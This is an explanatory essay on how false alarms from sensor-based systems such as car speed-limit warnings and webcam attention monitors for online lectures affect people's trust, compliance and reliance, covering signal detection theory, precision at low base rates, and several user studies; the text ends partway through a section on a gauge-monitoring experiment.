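# How people react when AI sensors intervene by mistake, and why false alarms wear down trust and attention

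## How a detector decides to intervene, and why many alarms are false

A false alarm is a warning or other intervention by a machine when the condition it signals is absent. Since 2024, for example, new cars in Europe have had to carry a system that shows the current speed limit and sounds a warning when the driver exceeds it. The system gets the limit from a camera that reads road signs and from a digital map, and sometimes it has the wrong one. According to The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026*, some cars read signs poorly or match them to the wrong road. A driver keeping to the limit on a main road can then hear a warning based on the lower limit of the side street next to it.

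What Car?'s *2026 car safety update* gives some idea of how often cars get the speed limit wrong. The magazine rode in a Volvo EX90 on a 35-mile demonstration by Euro NCAP, which awards new cars their safety stars. The Volvo detected 76% of the changes in speed limit and displayed the correct limit for 80% of the drive. It scored worst of the five cars taking part, while the best, a Kia EV3, scored 92% overall. Euro NCAP warned against reading much into so short a route, since its official test covers at least 2,000 km in three or more countries. Some drivers find the warnings so annoying that they turn the system off when they get into the car. The magazine also describes attention monitors that warn drivers who are not distracted, and "phantom braking", in which a car brakes hard for something harmless. When Euro NCAP (2025) announced that it would start judging driver assistance on real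 roads, it acknowledged criticism of annoying warnings and intrusive interventions.

Similar software now monitors students for wandering attention, care-home residents for falls and public places for guns. In each system, a sensing module, usually a trained machine-learning model, estimates from sensor data whether some condition holds. If the estimate is strong enough, the system intervenes, for example by beeping, vibrating, braking or calling an ambulance. How people react to its mistakes depends a good deal on how many there are and whether they are false alarms or missed events, and both can largely be explained by arithmetic.

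### Four outcomes and a threshold

On any given occasion the condition is either present or absent, and the system either intervenes or stays silent. That leaves four possible outcomes.

| | Condition present | Condition absent |
|---|---|---|
| **System intervenes** | Hit | False alarm |
| **System stays silent** | Miss | Correct silence |

In a camera that monitors a room for falls, a sensing module turns the picture into a score for the strength of the evidence that someone has fallen. A person lying motionless on the kitchen floor scores high, and a person reading in a chair scores low. Someone who drops heavily onto a sofa scores in between, as does someone who has fallen by sliding slowly out of bed. The system intervenes when the score reaches a threshold. Because the scores of falls and non-falls overlap, no threshold separates them cleanly. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but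 increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, is the standard tool for analysing this. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) describes its two main quantities, the threshold and the sensitivity. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average score when the condition is present and the average score when it is absent, measured in standard deviations. (Doctors use "sensitivity" differently, for the share of real cases that a test catches.) Better sensors or a better model raise d′. Moving the threshold doesn't change d′ and only reduces one type of error by increasing the other.

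Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, built four versions of an alarm for a laboratory task. All four had a d′ of 2.32, meaning they were equally good at telling events from non-events, and they differed only in their threshold. The strictest version caught 67% of events and flagged 3% of non-events. The next caught 75% and flagged 5%, the next 85% and 10%, and the loosest 91% and 15%.

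### Why designers set the threshold low

Makers of safety systems mostly choose a low alarm threshold. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, call this the fail-safe approach. It aims to miss as few critical events as possible, so the alarm goes off at the slightest deviation from normal. The approach assumes that a miss does more harm than a false alarm. *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value* also names concern over legal liability as one reason why clinical alarms flag so much. The manufacturers' choice is understandable, because a monitor that stays silent while a patient dies is a single, identifiable failure, whereas the harm from false alarms is spread in small amounts across thousands of people.

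There is also a good argument that a low threshold is correct. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, applies it to the body's defences, such as panic, pain and vomiting. Suppose an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and a lion attack does harm equivalent to 10,000. If running gives complete protection, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 100/10,000, or 1%. An animal that runs from noises with exactly that chance of being a lion will run unnecessarily 99 times in 100 on average, and still be behaving as well as it could. People put up with smoke detectors that react to toast for the same reason.

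In Nesse's example, the alarm triggers the response directly, but most machine alarms rely on a person to respond, and that person remembers earlier alarms. Wickens and Colcombe write in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that designers do not always realise that a high rate of false alarms can lead the operator to ignore the alarm, in which case the low threshold protects nobody. Even so, they do not oppose low thresholds. They had student pilots steer a simulated aircraft while a traffic display warned of possible collisions. One version of the display produced equal numbers of misses and false alerts, and the other produced four false alerts for every miss. With the second version, the pilots responded to alerts less readily but judged the conflicts more accurately and steered better.

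### Rare events and precision

Precision, which medical papers call positive predictive value, is the share of alarms that are correct. It depends on both the detector and the base rate, which is how often the condition is present in the situations the system checks.

Suppose a detector makes 10,000 checks and the condition is present in 1% of them. The detector catches 95% of the real events and flags 5% of the non-events. It therefore raises 95 true alarms from the 100 real events and 495 false alarms from the 9,900 non-events. Its precision, the share of alarms that are true, is 95 out of 590, or 16%, so about five in six alarms are false.

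With a base rate of 20%, the same detector catches 1,900 of 2,000 events and flags 400 of 8,000 non-events, so 83% of its alarms are true even though the software has not changed.

| Base rate | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct silences | Precision | Share of silences that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 5 | 495 | 9,405 | 16% | 99.95% |
| 20% | 1,900 | 100 | 400 | 7,600 | 83% | 98.7% |
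| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 250 | 4,750 | 95% | 95% |

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. If h is the share of events the detector catches, f the share of non-events it flags and b the base rate, then

precision = hb / (hb + f(1 − b)).

When b is small, the term containing f is much larger than the rest. A detector that caught all 100 of the rare events would still have a precision of only 17%. Cutting the share of flagged non-events from 5% to 1% instead would raise precision to 49%. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made this point about cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, before such warnings were common. Because collisions are so rare, even a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate will give mostly false warnings.

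Laboratory experiments tend to use high base rates, like the one in the last row of the table, because they need plenty of events in an hour. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, a simulated quality check, half of the products were faulty. A detector that performs well in such an experiment can still give mostly false alarms in a kitchen or a car, where real events are rarer.

When events are rare, a low threshold also produces many false alarms for each real event it catches. Here are the four settings that Zuniga and colleagues used, applied to 10,000 checks with a base rate of 1%. Events were far more frequent in their own task.

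| Events caught / non-events flagged | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% / 3% | 67 | 33 | 297 | 18% |
| 75% / 5% | 75 | 25 | 495 | 13% |
| 85% / 10% | 85 | 15 | 990 | 8% |
| 91% / 15% | 91 | 9 | 1,485 | 6% |

Going from the first setting to the second catches eight more events and adds 198 false alarms, about 25 for each extra event. The next step costs about 50 false alarms per extra event, and the last about 80. Whether a step is worth taking depends on how bad a miss is. Meyer and Kuchar give the exact condition for the best threshold. Write C for what a false alarm costs over and above a correct silence, and V for what a miss costs over and above a hit. The best threshold is the score that is β times as likely to come from an event as from a non-event, where

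β = ((1 − b) / b) × (C / V).

The best threshold is lower when a miss is worse and higher when the event is rarer. With a base rate of 1% and a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm, β is about 5, which is very close to the strictest of the four settings, where a third of all events are missed. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the best threshold lies between the two loosest settings. A low threshold is therefore justified only if a miss is worse than a false alarm by enough to outweigh the rarity of the event.

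### Trust, compliance and reliance

When people say that false alarms destroy trust, they can mean several different things. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. Researchers usually measure this attitude by questionnaire, and it doesn't always match what people do with the machine. An operator may trust a system but not switch it on, because there is no time or because switching it on is more trouble than it saves. A person who has no faith in a smoke detector may still get up and look, since looking takes little effort.

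Trust can be too high as well as too low. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose navigation system failed. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They also cite paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* makes a useful distinction between two behaviours, compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting on an alert. Reliance is attending to other things while the system is silent, on the assumption that all is well. A nurse complies when she goes to the bedside because the monitor sounds, and she relies on the monitor when she does paperwork while it is quiet instead of checking the patient.

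*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, states a prediction that follows from Meyer's analysis. Precision should be the only aspect of the detector's errors that affects compliance, because someone who hears an alarm needs to know how often alarms like it are right. Reliance should depend only on how often silence is correct (the last column of the base-rate table above), because someone who hears nothing needs to know how often silence is safe. False alarms should therefore wear down compliance but not reliance, and misses should do the opposite. The gauge-monitoring experiment in the next section tests this prediction.

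Meyer and Kuchar model an ideal user who has her own evidence and her own threshold for acting on it. In their example, the user and the alarm are equally sensitive (d′ = 1 for each), events occur half the time, and a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. On a scale where zero lies midway between the average scores for events and non-events, the user working alone should act on anything above −0.69. She should lower her threshold to −1.32 when the alarm sounds and raise it to 0.31 when it is silent. The drop of 0.63 is her compliance, and the rise of 1.01 is her reliance. Reliance is larger here because the alarm has a low threshold, so its silence is stronger evidence than its sound. Wiczorek and Meyer also measure compliance and reliance by comparing the thresholds people use with and without the system.

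### When ignoring an alarm is reasonable

Let p be the precision of an alarm, C the cost of answering a false one and V the net benefit of answering a true one. (These are the same C and V as in the formula for the threshold, since the benefit of answering a true alarm is the difference between a miss and a hit.) Answering brings V with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p. It is worthwhile on average if

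pV > (1 − p)C, that is, if p > C / (V + C).

With C = 1 and V = 20, the cut-off is 1/21, or about 5%. The detector from the worked example has a precision of 16%, well above the cut-off. Out of 100 alarms, answering the 16 true ones gains 320 and answering the 84 false ones loses 84, so a person who ignores that detector because "it's nearly always wrong" is making a mistake. But if answering a true alarm gains only five times as much as answering a false one loses, the cut-off rises to 17%, and ignoring the detector becomes the right choice by a small margin.

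Medicine has used this rule for a long time. *The threshold model revisited* traces it to Pauker and Kassirer's model, which gives the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the cut-off from the benefit of treating the sick and the harm of treating the healthy. The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer from people's choices how bad they consider each error. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Nesse's rule for the lion is the same rule in different notation, with C = 100 and V = 9,900.

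In the experiment by Zuniga and colleagues, people behaved roughly as the rule recommends. They earned three points a second for tracking a moving box, and could earn 100 more by answering a true alarm on a second, hidden screen. If a look at that screen takes two seconds, they lose about six points, so the cut-off is around a 6% chance that the alarm is true. The alarms were right more often than not in all four versions, and participants answered about 97% of them. That share hardly changed with the threshold. Zuniga and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any real penalty for responding to a false alarm, which seems right. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about settings where responding carries a large penalty.

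A detector's alarms can be worth answering even when its threshold is badly placed. Even the loosest of the four settings in the second table has a precision just above 5%, so with V = 20 a user does better to answer its alarms than to ignore them all. But over the 10,000 checks, answering every alarm at that setting brings a net benefit of 335, compared with 1,043 at the strictest.

The p in the rule is the probability that *this* alarm is true, given everything the user knows, and the user often knows something that the system does not. A driver who has just passed a speed-limit sign can ignore a warning that contradicts it, however good the system's record. A detector also adds little when the user's own judgement is much better. In Meyer and Kuchar's calculations, a person with a d′ of 1 who makes the best possible use of an alarm with a d′ of 0.5 reaches a d′ of only 1.08, and one who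 gives such an alarm too much weight can do worse than with no alarm.

C and V may also fall on different people. Meyer and Kuchar assume in their model that the operator's costs and benefits are those of the whole system, but often they are not. The driver puts up with the warnings, while pedestrians get most of the benefit. A driver who switches the warnings off may be reasoning correctly about his own costs and still be making the road more dangerous. C also varies with the response and the situation. It is much lower for a glance at a screen than for an evacuation, so a precision that justifies the glance may not justify the evacuation, and it rises when the person is already busy with something else.

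Users have to learn an alarm's precision from experience, and when events are rare they may hear dozens of false alarms before the first true one. The cry-wolf effect is a weaker or slower response to alerts after experiencing false ones. Alarm fatigue is the reduced response of staff, especially nurses, who are exposed to many alarms, most of which need no action. Whether either response is a mistake depends on the alarms' precision and on how important it is to respond to a true one.

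## An attention monitor for online lectures

Learners spend roughly 30% of their study time thinking about something else, Bodonhelyi, Curinier and colleagues report in *Automatic Mind Wandering Detection in Educational Settings* (2026). A classroom teacher can see some of this and react, but nobody can do that for a student watching a recorded lecture at home. Researchers have therefore built software that watches the student through a camera and intervenes when attention seems to lapse. Its mistakes do little harm compared with missed falls or car crashes, and lapses are common, so it is convenient for studying how false alarms affect people. Arakawa and Yakura argue in *Mindless Attractor* (2021) that a subtle enough intervention will hardly bother people even when it comes at the wrong moment.

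### Telling students to pay attention

*Gaze tutor* (2012), by D'Mello, Olney and colleagues, describes one of the early systems, a teaching program with an animated tutor on the screen and an eye tracker below it. If the tracker picked up no gaze for five seconds, the tutor made a remark such as "Please pay attention" or "I'm over here, you know." In an experiment with 48 students, these remarks brought the students' eyes back. They also learned more on questions that needed deep reasoning, although they felt hardly any more motivated or engaged.

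Hutt, Krasich and colleagues point out in *Breaking out of the Lab* that the five-second rule could not distinguish a student who had drifted off from one who had closed her eyes to concentrate on the tutor's voice, or from one whose eyes the tracker had lost.

Arakawa and Yakura have two further worries about telling people to pay attention. The first is that people may not want to. A pilot who hears a collision alert wants to obey it, but a student enjoying something on her phone may not, and some of Gaze Tutor's students never followed its remarks. The second is that false alarms distract people who are already listening, and after a few of them those people may stop responding.

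### Changing the lecturer's voice

Their alternative comes from Mindless Computing, an approach to changing behaviour that Adams, Costa and two colleagues proposed in 2015. It uses technology that works without needing the user's conscious awareness. *Mindless Computing* gives two examples. One is a plate that creates an illusion about how much food is on it. The other is a phone app that influences how people speak by changing the pitch of their voice and playing it back through headphones as they talk.

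The diner can see the plate, so "mindless" here doesn't mean invisible. *Persuasive technologies for modifying food habits*, a review, uses the term "mindless approach" even for diet apps that offer ready-made plans or let users bet money on losing weight. Guiding people's attention with cues they cannot perceive is more ambitious. *Adversarial Attacks on Human Vision* (2022) describes laboratory studies in which cues such as very fast flicker seemed to do this, but most of the studies used artificial displays and inferred attention from reaction times.

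Speakers often change their tone to regain an audience's attention, and Arakawa and Yakura used software to do the same to a lecturer's voice. It doubled or halved the volume, or raised or lowered the pitch by one tone. It switched the change on and off every three seconds, because listeners would soon get used to a constant change. They chose sound because a student looking at a phone can't see the screen but rarely mutes the lecture, and they ruled out signals such as wrist vibrations because those need an extra device. They kept the speaking speed the same so that the method would also work for live lectures.

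### The first experiment: a person does the sensing

Ten people watched a 30-minute lecture on urban sociology over Zoom. They knew they would have to write a short summary, and they could use their phones. For half of the lecture, an experimenter watched each of them by webcam, pressing one button when the person's attention left the video and another when it came back. At each lapse, the software chose at random whether to start changing the speaker's voice or do nothing, and hid the choice from the experimenter.

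People refocused on the lecture after an average of 17.7 seconds when the voice changed and 32.3 seconds when it didn't. Their scores on a standard mental workload questionnaire did not differ significantly between the half with interventions (26) and the half without (27). Three participants noticed no intervention, although the researchers had told them to expect one, and they too refocused faster with it (15.9 seconds against 28.3). Five participants noticed the changes in volume, but nobody noticed the changes in pitch, and nobody found the interventions annoying.

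The random choice at each lapse makes this a decent test of whether the voice change works. The result is a little less secure than its p-value (below 0.0001) suggests, because the calculation seems to treat every lapse as independent, even though they all came from the same ten people.

The evidence that the intervention works without conscious awareness is weaker. Arakawa and Yakura infer this from the workload scores, but a small, non-significant difference among ten people doesn't show that workload stayed the same. People can also notice something without finding it tiring, and half of the participants did notice the changes. At most, the data support the conclusion that the changes were mild and that some people responded without being aware of them. The experiment also had few if any false alarms, because a person decided when to intervene.

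### The second experiment: a webcam does the sensing

For the second experiment, Arakawa and Yakura replaced the button with a sensing module. Fifteen times a second, one trained model found the face in the webcam picture, another located key points on it, and the software used those points to calculate which way the head was facing. Before the lecture, each participant turned their head to follow a red circle around the edge of the screen. The largest turn in each direction became that person's limit. When participants turned past their limit, the software classed them as distracted and intervened until they turned back.

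Twenty people watched another 30-minute lecture, this time on social sciences, in three 10-minute parts in random order. In one part the software changed the voice as before. In another it played a tenth-of-a-second beep every three seconds until the person looked back. In the third it did nothing. An experimenter, who did not know which part was running, again recorded when each person was distracted.

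Both interventions cut the total time that people spent distracted, by about 1.2 standard deviations for the voice change and 1.1 for the beep, with no significant difference between them. People lost focus just as often in all three parts, so the interventions shortened lapses without preventing them. After each part with an intervention, participants filled in a questionnaire on whether they would want to use such a system. The voice change scored 0.70 standard deviations higher than the beep (p = 0.005), a fairly large difference.

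### How often the webcam was wrong

Arakawa and Yakura compared the module's output with the experimenter's notes for all three parts and reported the result in total minutes across the 20 people.

| | Software: distracted | Software: attentive |
|---|---|---|
| **Experimenter: distracted** | 70.7 (hits) | 51.4 (misses) |
| **Experimenter: attentive** | 78.0 (false alarms) | 435.4 (correct silences) |

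The software agreed with the experimenter for 435.4 + 70.7 = 506.1 of the 635.5 minutes, an accuracy of 79.6%. Arakawa and Yakura note that this is close to the 82–85% of an earlier detector that also used only head pose. But people were attentive for 513.4 of the minutes, or 81%, so software that never intervened would have been slightly more accurate. Accuracy is a poor measure when one state is much more common than the other, because a detector can score well by always reporting the common one.

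The software classed 148.7 minutes as distracted, and 70.7 of them were, a precision of about 48%. It caught 58% of the 122.1 distracted minutes and wrongly flagged 15% of the attentive ones. Random flagging would have had a precision of only 19%, the base rate, so the software did better than chance. Its d′ works out at about 1.2, roughly half that of the laboratory alarms that Zuniga and colleagues built. If the errors were spread evenly over the three parts, the average person heard about 25 beeps while paying attention and 22 while distracted, all within ten minutes.

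The experimenter's notes can also be wrong, because they are based on how a person looks through a webcam. Someone who gazes at the screen while planning dinner counts as attentive. Bodonhelyi and colleagues point out that no objective marker of mind wandering exists, so researchers have to check their detectors against people's own reports of their thoughts.

Detectors for mind wandering itself do no better. *EduGage* (2026) collects some of their results as F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of real cases caught. The head-pose module's F1 is 52%, though for the easier task of spotting people who look away. One eye-movement detector scored 47% on people watching lectures, where chance would give 30%. Another scored 59% on recorded data from school classrooms but only 40% live, where chance would give 24%. Bodonhelyi and colleagues tested 13 kinds of model on 14 datasets and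 describe webcams as the practical choice for home use, though usually a less accurate one.

Some developers build alerts on top of such detectors anyway. *NeuroPilot* (2025) presents a system that reads a student's brain waves during online lectures and alerts the student when attention drops. *Safeguarding Privacy* (2026) presents a webcam detector, but its discussion of future work states that the detector has to improve before anyone uses it to intervene, because false predictions could distract or irritate people.

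### What people said about the beep

Several participants in the second experiment complained about the beep. One said it was frustrating and broke their concentration, especially when they were already focused. Another said it drowned out the lecturer and was more disruptive than having no system. A third thought at first that it might be a useful signal, but it kept ringing while they were paying attention. "As a result, I stopped caring about the sound," this person said, describing a cry-wolf effect that took only a few minutes to develop.

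A fourth participant was "disgusted" when the alarm rang while they were looking up an unfamiliar word on their phone. Arakawa and Yakura count this as a correct detection, and by the module's definition it was, since the participant had turned away from the screen. But the participant was working on the lecture, so the alarm was false if the aim is to detect inattention rather than head position.

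The rule from the previous section assumes that an alert is a burden only if the person acts on it. At a precision of 48%, the rule makes an alert worth answering unless a needless response does about as much harm as a useful one does good. Looking back at a lecture takes almost no effort, so by this rule the participant who stopped caring seems to have made a mistake. But a beep in the middle of a sentence covers the lecturer's words whether or not anyone responds. A false beep also tells the listener nothing new, because she already knows whether she is paying attention.

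Participants preferred the voice change to the beep. One hardly noticed it but felt that they had concentrated best during that part. Another heard the pitch go up, found it slightly strange and turned back to the video. They said that, unlike the beep, it didn't feel like being told off. Someone in the first experiment had also said that the computer seemed to be recommending that they concentrate, rather than warning them. A published guideline for AI products advises designers to make unwanted actions easy to dismiss, and Arakawa and Yakura suggest that an intervention people don't mind meets the same need.

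### Did the false alarms cause the dislike?

Arakawa and Yakura conclude that people disliked the beep because of its false alarms, and they call the voice change "false-positive resistant" in the paper's title. The comments make the first claim plausible for at least one or two people, but the experiment can't establish it because it didn't vary the rate of false alarms. The complaint about the phone suggests that the beep might have been nearly as unpopular with a perfect detector. Arakawa and Yakura acknowledge that they don't know how people would feel about alerts from a much more accurate module.

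A better test would use four conditions, with each intervention triggered once by the webcam and once by an experimenter's button, as in the first experiment. If people minded the beep much less when a person triggered it, and felt the same about the voice change either way, the title would be justified. The existing data might also help a little. The module's accuracy ranged from 65% to 93% across participants, so one could check whether the participants with the least accurate detection disliked the beep most.

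The two interventions differ in more than how noticeable they are. The beep covers speech, while the voice change alters it. The beep is also always the same and sounds like a reprimand. A softer alert, such as birdsong or a small lamp on the screen, might have closed much of the gap, and Arakawa and Yakura say that better alerts should be tried. Eight of the 20 participants had taken part in the first experiment, so they had already heard the voice change but not the beep.

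No one measured how false alarms from the voice change affect listeners, either. The workload questionnaire was part of the first experiment, in which the voice changed only when a person had judged the listener to be distracted. An attentive student may find it hard to follow a lecturer whose voice drops to half volume for three seconds, even if the student never wonders why it dropped.

The parts lasted ten minutes, too short to show whether people get used to the change. Adams and colleagues say that mindless interventions keep working over time, but Arakawa and Yakura admit that they can't rule out habituation. They suggest making the lecturer sound like the listener, or someone the listener knows, if it happens. They asked for written summaries but did not measure learning. Nobody appears to have published a replication in the five years since.

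Hutt and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of errors, in a tutoring program for school biology lessons. The program uses eye movements to estimate the likelihood that a student's mind is wandering, and the researchers assumed from the start that it would often be wrong. After asking students and teachers what brings attention back, they chose prompts that do little harm to a student who is already listening, which they call "fail-soft". The program repeats a point and mentions that it will be on the quiz, or asks a question about it, sometimes using the student's name. It never interrupts its own sentence with a prompt, and it leaves at least 90 seconds between prompts.

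In a trial with 184 students, 107 received prompts based on the detector, 41 received the same prompts at times unrelated to their attention, and 36 received none. The badly timed prompts did no measurable harm. The groups did equally well on a test right after the lesson and gave similar ratings for interest and pressure. Good timing helped a little, in that students who had started with low knowledge remembered more three weeks later if the detector had prompted them exactly once. This finding needs confirming because the number of prompts depended on how many each student triggered, not on random assignment.

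These prompts were clearly audible, so people can tolerate a mistaken intervention even when they notice it. But students received only about 1.4 prompts in a session of roughly 15 minutes, far fewer than the beeps in Arakawa and Yakura's experiment.

### Attention monitors in real courses

Most of these students used the software once or twice, with a researcher watching. *IntelliEye* (Robal, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) describes an attention monitor that ran for 74 days in a free online course on aeronautical engineering. If the student's face disappeared from the webcam picture while the mouse was still, or if the student switched to another browser tab, the software paused the video, rang a bell or flashed a red border around it. Each student got only one of these three responses.

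Of 2,612 students, 2,049 had suitable equipment, and 658 of those (32%) tried the monitor at least once. In total, 938 students switched it off for good, many without ever trying it, and 379 of them gave a reason. The most common reason was that they didn't need it (35%). Another 17% mentioned privacy, 9% said it didn't work well, and 7% said the alerts disturbed them. Of the 27 students disturbed by the alerts, 24 had the pause or the bell.

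| Alert | Average lapse, earlier sessions | Average lapse, later sessions | Monitor left on for the whole session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video pauses | 0.6 min | 0.5 min | 39% |
| Bell | 0.5 min | 1.1 min | 39% |
| Flashing border | 3.7 min | 3.5 min | 52% |

Lapses were much shorter with the alerts that were harder to ignore, but students were more likely to switch those alerts off. The border was easy to miss, since a student who has looked away can't see it. *Exploring a Real-time Feedback Display of Non-Verbal Cues in Online Work Meetings* (2026) found the same trade-off with a sidebar that showed people how they were coming across. Participants often failed to notice it in one-to-one meetings, where the conversation moved fast. The voice change might avoid this trade-off, but only a trial of similar length could show whether it does.

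The monitor sent an alert every 36 seconds on average. Robal and colleagues take this as a sign of very frequent inattention, but they had no independent record of who was paying attention, so some of the alerts may have been false alarms. They had also left out calibration so that the software would be easy to use. None of the three types of alert led to measurable learning gains.

A newer platform, ViBe, doesn't leave the choice to students. *When Attention Guardrails Become Barriers to Learning* (Meenakshi V, Ayinampudi and colleagues, 2026) studied its use in an internship programme for Indian undergraduates. ViBe checks through the webcam that the right person is there, alone and visible, and it listens for speech. If something looks wrong for about two seconds, it rewinds the video to the start of the segment. In one course it raised 14,529 flags against 448 students, with a median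 of 20 per student and a maximum of 253. The log doesn't show which flags were right.

The researchers also collected written comments from 15 people who had left the programme's first course and 36 who had carried on. They didn't ask about monitoring, but 18 of the 51 responses mentioned it. Four of those who left gave it as their main reason, two of them because the software had misread them. It restarted the video when one of them moved their head, and it stopped the other at the camera check, before the first video. Students who stayed described rewinds while they were drinking water and identity warnings while they were taking notes.

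None of the 18 objected to monitoring as such, and several said it helped them focus. From this, Meenakshi V and colleagues argue that what follows a flag matters more than how often flags come. In line with this, they found no significant link between students' flag rates and how comfortable they felt, though they had matching data for only 103 people. They suggest replacing the rewind with a pause the student can dismiss, but they haven't tested this. The sample is small and leaves out anyone who refused to enrol because of the camera, which may be a fair number of people, judging by the privacy complaints in the aeronautics course.

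### Consent

People can't refuse an influence that they don't notice. A student who hears a beep can carry on texting, and Arakawa and Yakura wanted to get around that freedom. According to *Exploring Tactile Stimuli from a Wrist-Worn Device to Manipulate Subjective Time*, designers find effects of this kind useful because conscious reflection cannot block them. The psychologist B. J. Fogg, who started the study of persuasive technology in the 1990s, defined it as technology that changes attitudes or behaviour without coercion or deception. Secretly altering a lecturer's voice would be hard to fit into that definition. *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation* describes how later writers widened it to cover systems that work against their users' interests.

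Arakawa and Yakura reply that the voice change needn't be secret. They told all their participants to expect interventions, and it still worked. They imagine a feature that people turn on before an important lecture, say, and turn off afterwards. This is a good answer for a student who makes that choice, because she is planning ahead for when her motivation drops, like someone who puts the alarm clock across the room.

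This answer is weaker when someone else makes the choice. Arakawa and Yakura also propose the voice change for work meetings, where the employer may be the one who wants people to pay attention. A method that works on unmotivated people will appeal most to organisations whose students or staff would rather not have it. ViBe's students had to give formal consent to the camera before they could see the first video.

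Consent also depends on knowing how the system behaves, which is hard to learn from interventions that people barely notice. ViBe's students could complain that drinking water triggered the system because they saw the video rewind as they drank. A student whose lecturer occasionally goes quiet for three seconds can't tell how often the software is wrong, or whether she should turn it off. Designers could fix some of this by showing her, after the lecture, a list of the times when the software intervened.

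## A gauge-monitoring experiment: false alarms compared with misses

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) varied both false alarms and misses, whereas Arakawa and Yakura didn't vary the rate of false alarms. Some students watched a gauge with an alarm that made many mistakes of one kind or the other, while others had a perfect alarm or none. The experiment tested Meyer's prediction that false alarms reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance. The journal *Human Factors* published a version in 2007, and later papers often cite it as evidence that false alarms do more harm than misses.

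### Alarms in a simulated drone

The experiment grew out of studies in which pilots flew a simulated drone. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, had 39 student pilots fly to a series of targets, look for camouflaged objects on the way and watch the aircraft's system gauges. Ten system failures occurred during the session. One group had no aid, and a second had an alarm sound that was always correct. A third group's aid gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and a fourth group's missed three failures and gave one false alarm. An eye tracker recorded where the pilots looked.

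| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the gauges (quiet periods) | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Delay between alert and first look (busy periods) | – | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Failures detected (busy periods) | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

These results mostly fit Meyer's prediction. Pilots with the miss-prone aid watched the gauges more than pilots with no aid, but when an alert sounded they looked as quickly as those with the perfect aid. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds to look, and then spent about seven seconds longer than the perfect-aid group checking the gauges before they responded. These differences mattered only when the pilots were busy, and in quiet periods every group caught every failure.

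Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid spent 11% of their time looking at the gauges, about twice as much as those with the perfect aid. If false alarms affect only compliance, these pilots should have relied on the aid when it was silent and looked elsewhere. Wickens and colleagues suspected that false alarms had made the pilots distrust the aid in general. But this aid had also missed a failure, so some checking was sensible, and with ten failures and about ten pilots per group, the experiment was too small to show whether they were right.

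### The gauge and the four conditions

Dixon and colleagues therefore built a simpler task with many more errors, and with an aid that was prone to false alarms but never missed anything. The 32 undergraduates earned $9 an hour plus bonuses. They used a joystick to hold a ball steady at the top of the screen as it drifted towards the edge of a box. Below it was the gauge, on which a bar showed thousands and a needle showed hundreds. Two numbers above the gauge gave the ideal value and the permitted deviation. If these were 5,500 and 800, for instance, a student had to work out that readings from 4,700 to 6,300 were safe, remember that range, and press a key if the reading left it. Dixon and colleagues made the gauge hard to read on purpose, partly because many real gauges are.

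The numbers changed every 30 seconds, at the start of each trial. Each student did 20 practice trials and then 80 that counted. Half of those 80 contained a fault, which began between 5 and 12 seconds into the trial. The aid was a synthesised voice that said the word "one". At the end of each trial, the screen flashed green or red to show whether the student had answered correctly.

| Aid | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct silences | Precision | Share of silences that are correct |
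|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 100% |
| False-alarm-prone | 40 | 0 | 32 | 8 | 56% | 100% |
| Miss-prone | 8 | 32 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 56% |

The two faulty aids were each right on 60% of trials but made opposite kinds of mistake. The researchers told the students beforehand whether their aid was perfect and, if not, which kind of mistake it tended to make. A student with the false-alarm-prone aid therefore had good reason to ignore the gauge until the voice spoke, and then to check it. A student with the miss-prone aid could obey the voice without looking, but had to watch the gauge the rest of the time.

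### Detection, speed and tracking

Dixon and colleagues scored detection with d′, which here measures how well a student, with any help from the aid, distinguished trials with a fault from trials without one. A student who is equally likely to miss a fault and to report one that isn't there is right on about 94% of trials at a d′ of 3.03 and 85% at 2.04.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
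|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time, all faults | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time, faults the aid announced | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Tracking error (lower is better) | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |

The 2006 report gives tracking figures of 98 with no aid and 131 with the perfect aid, but it describes tracking as better with the perfect aid, by a margin just short of significance. The two figures are almost certainly swapped, so the table reverses them.

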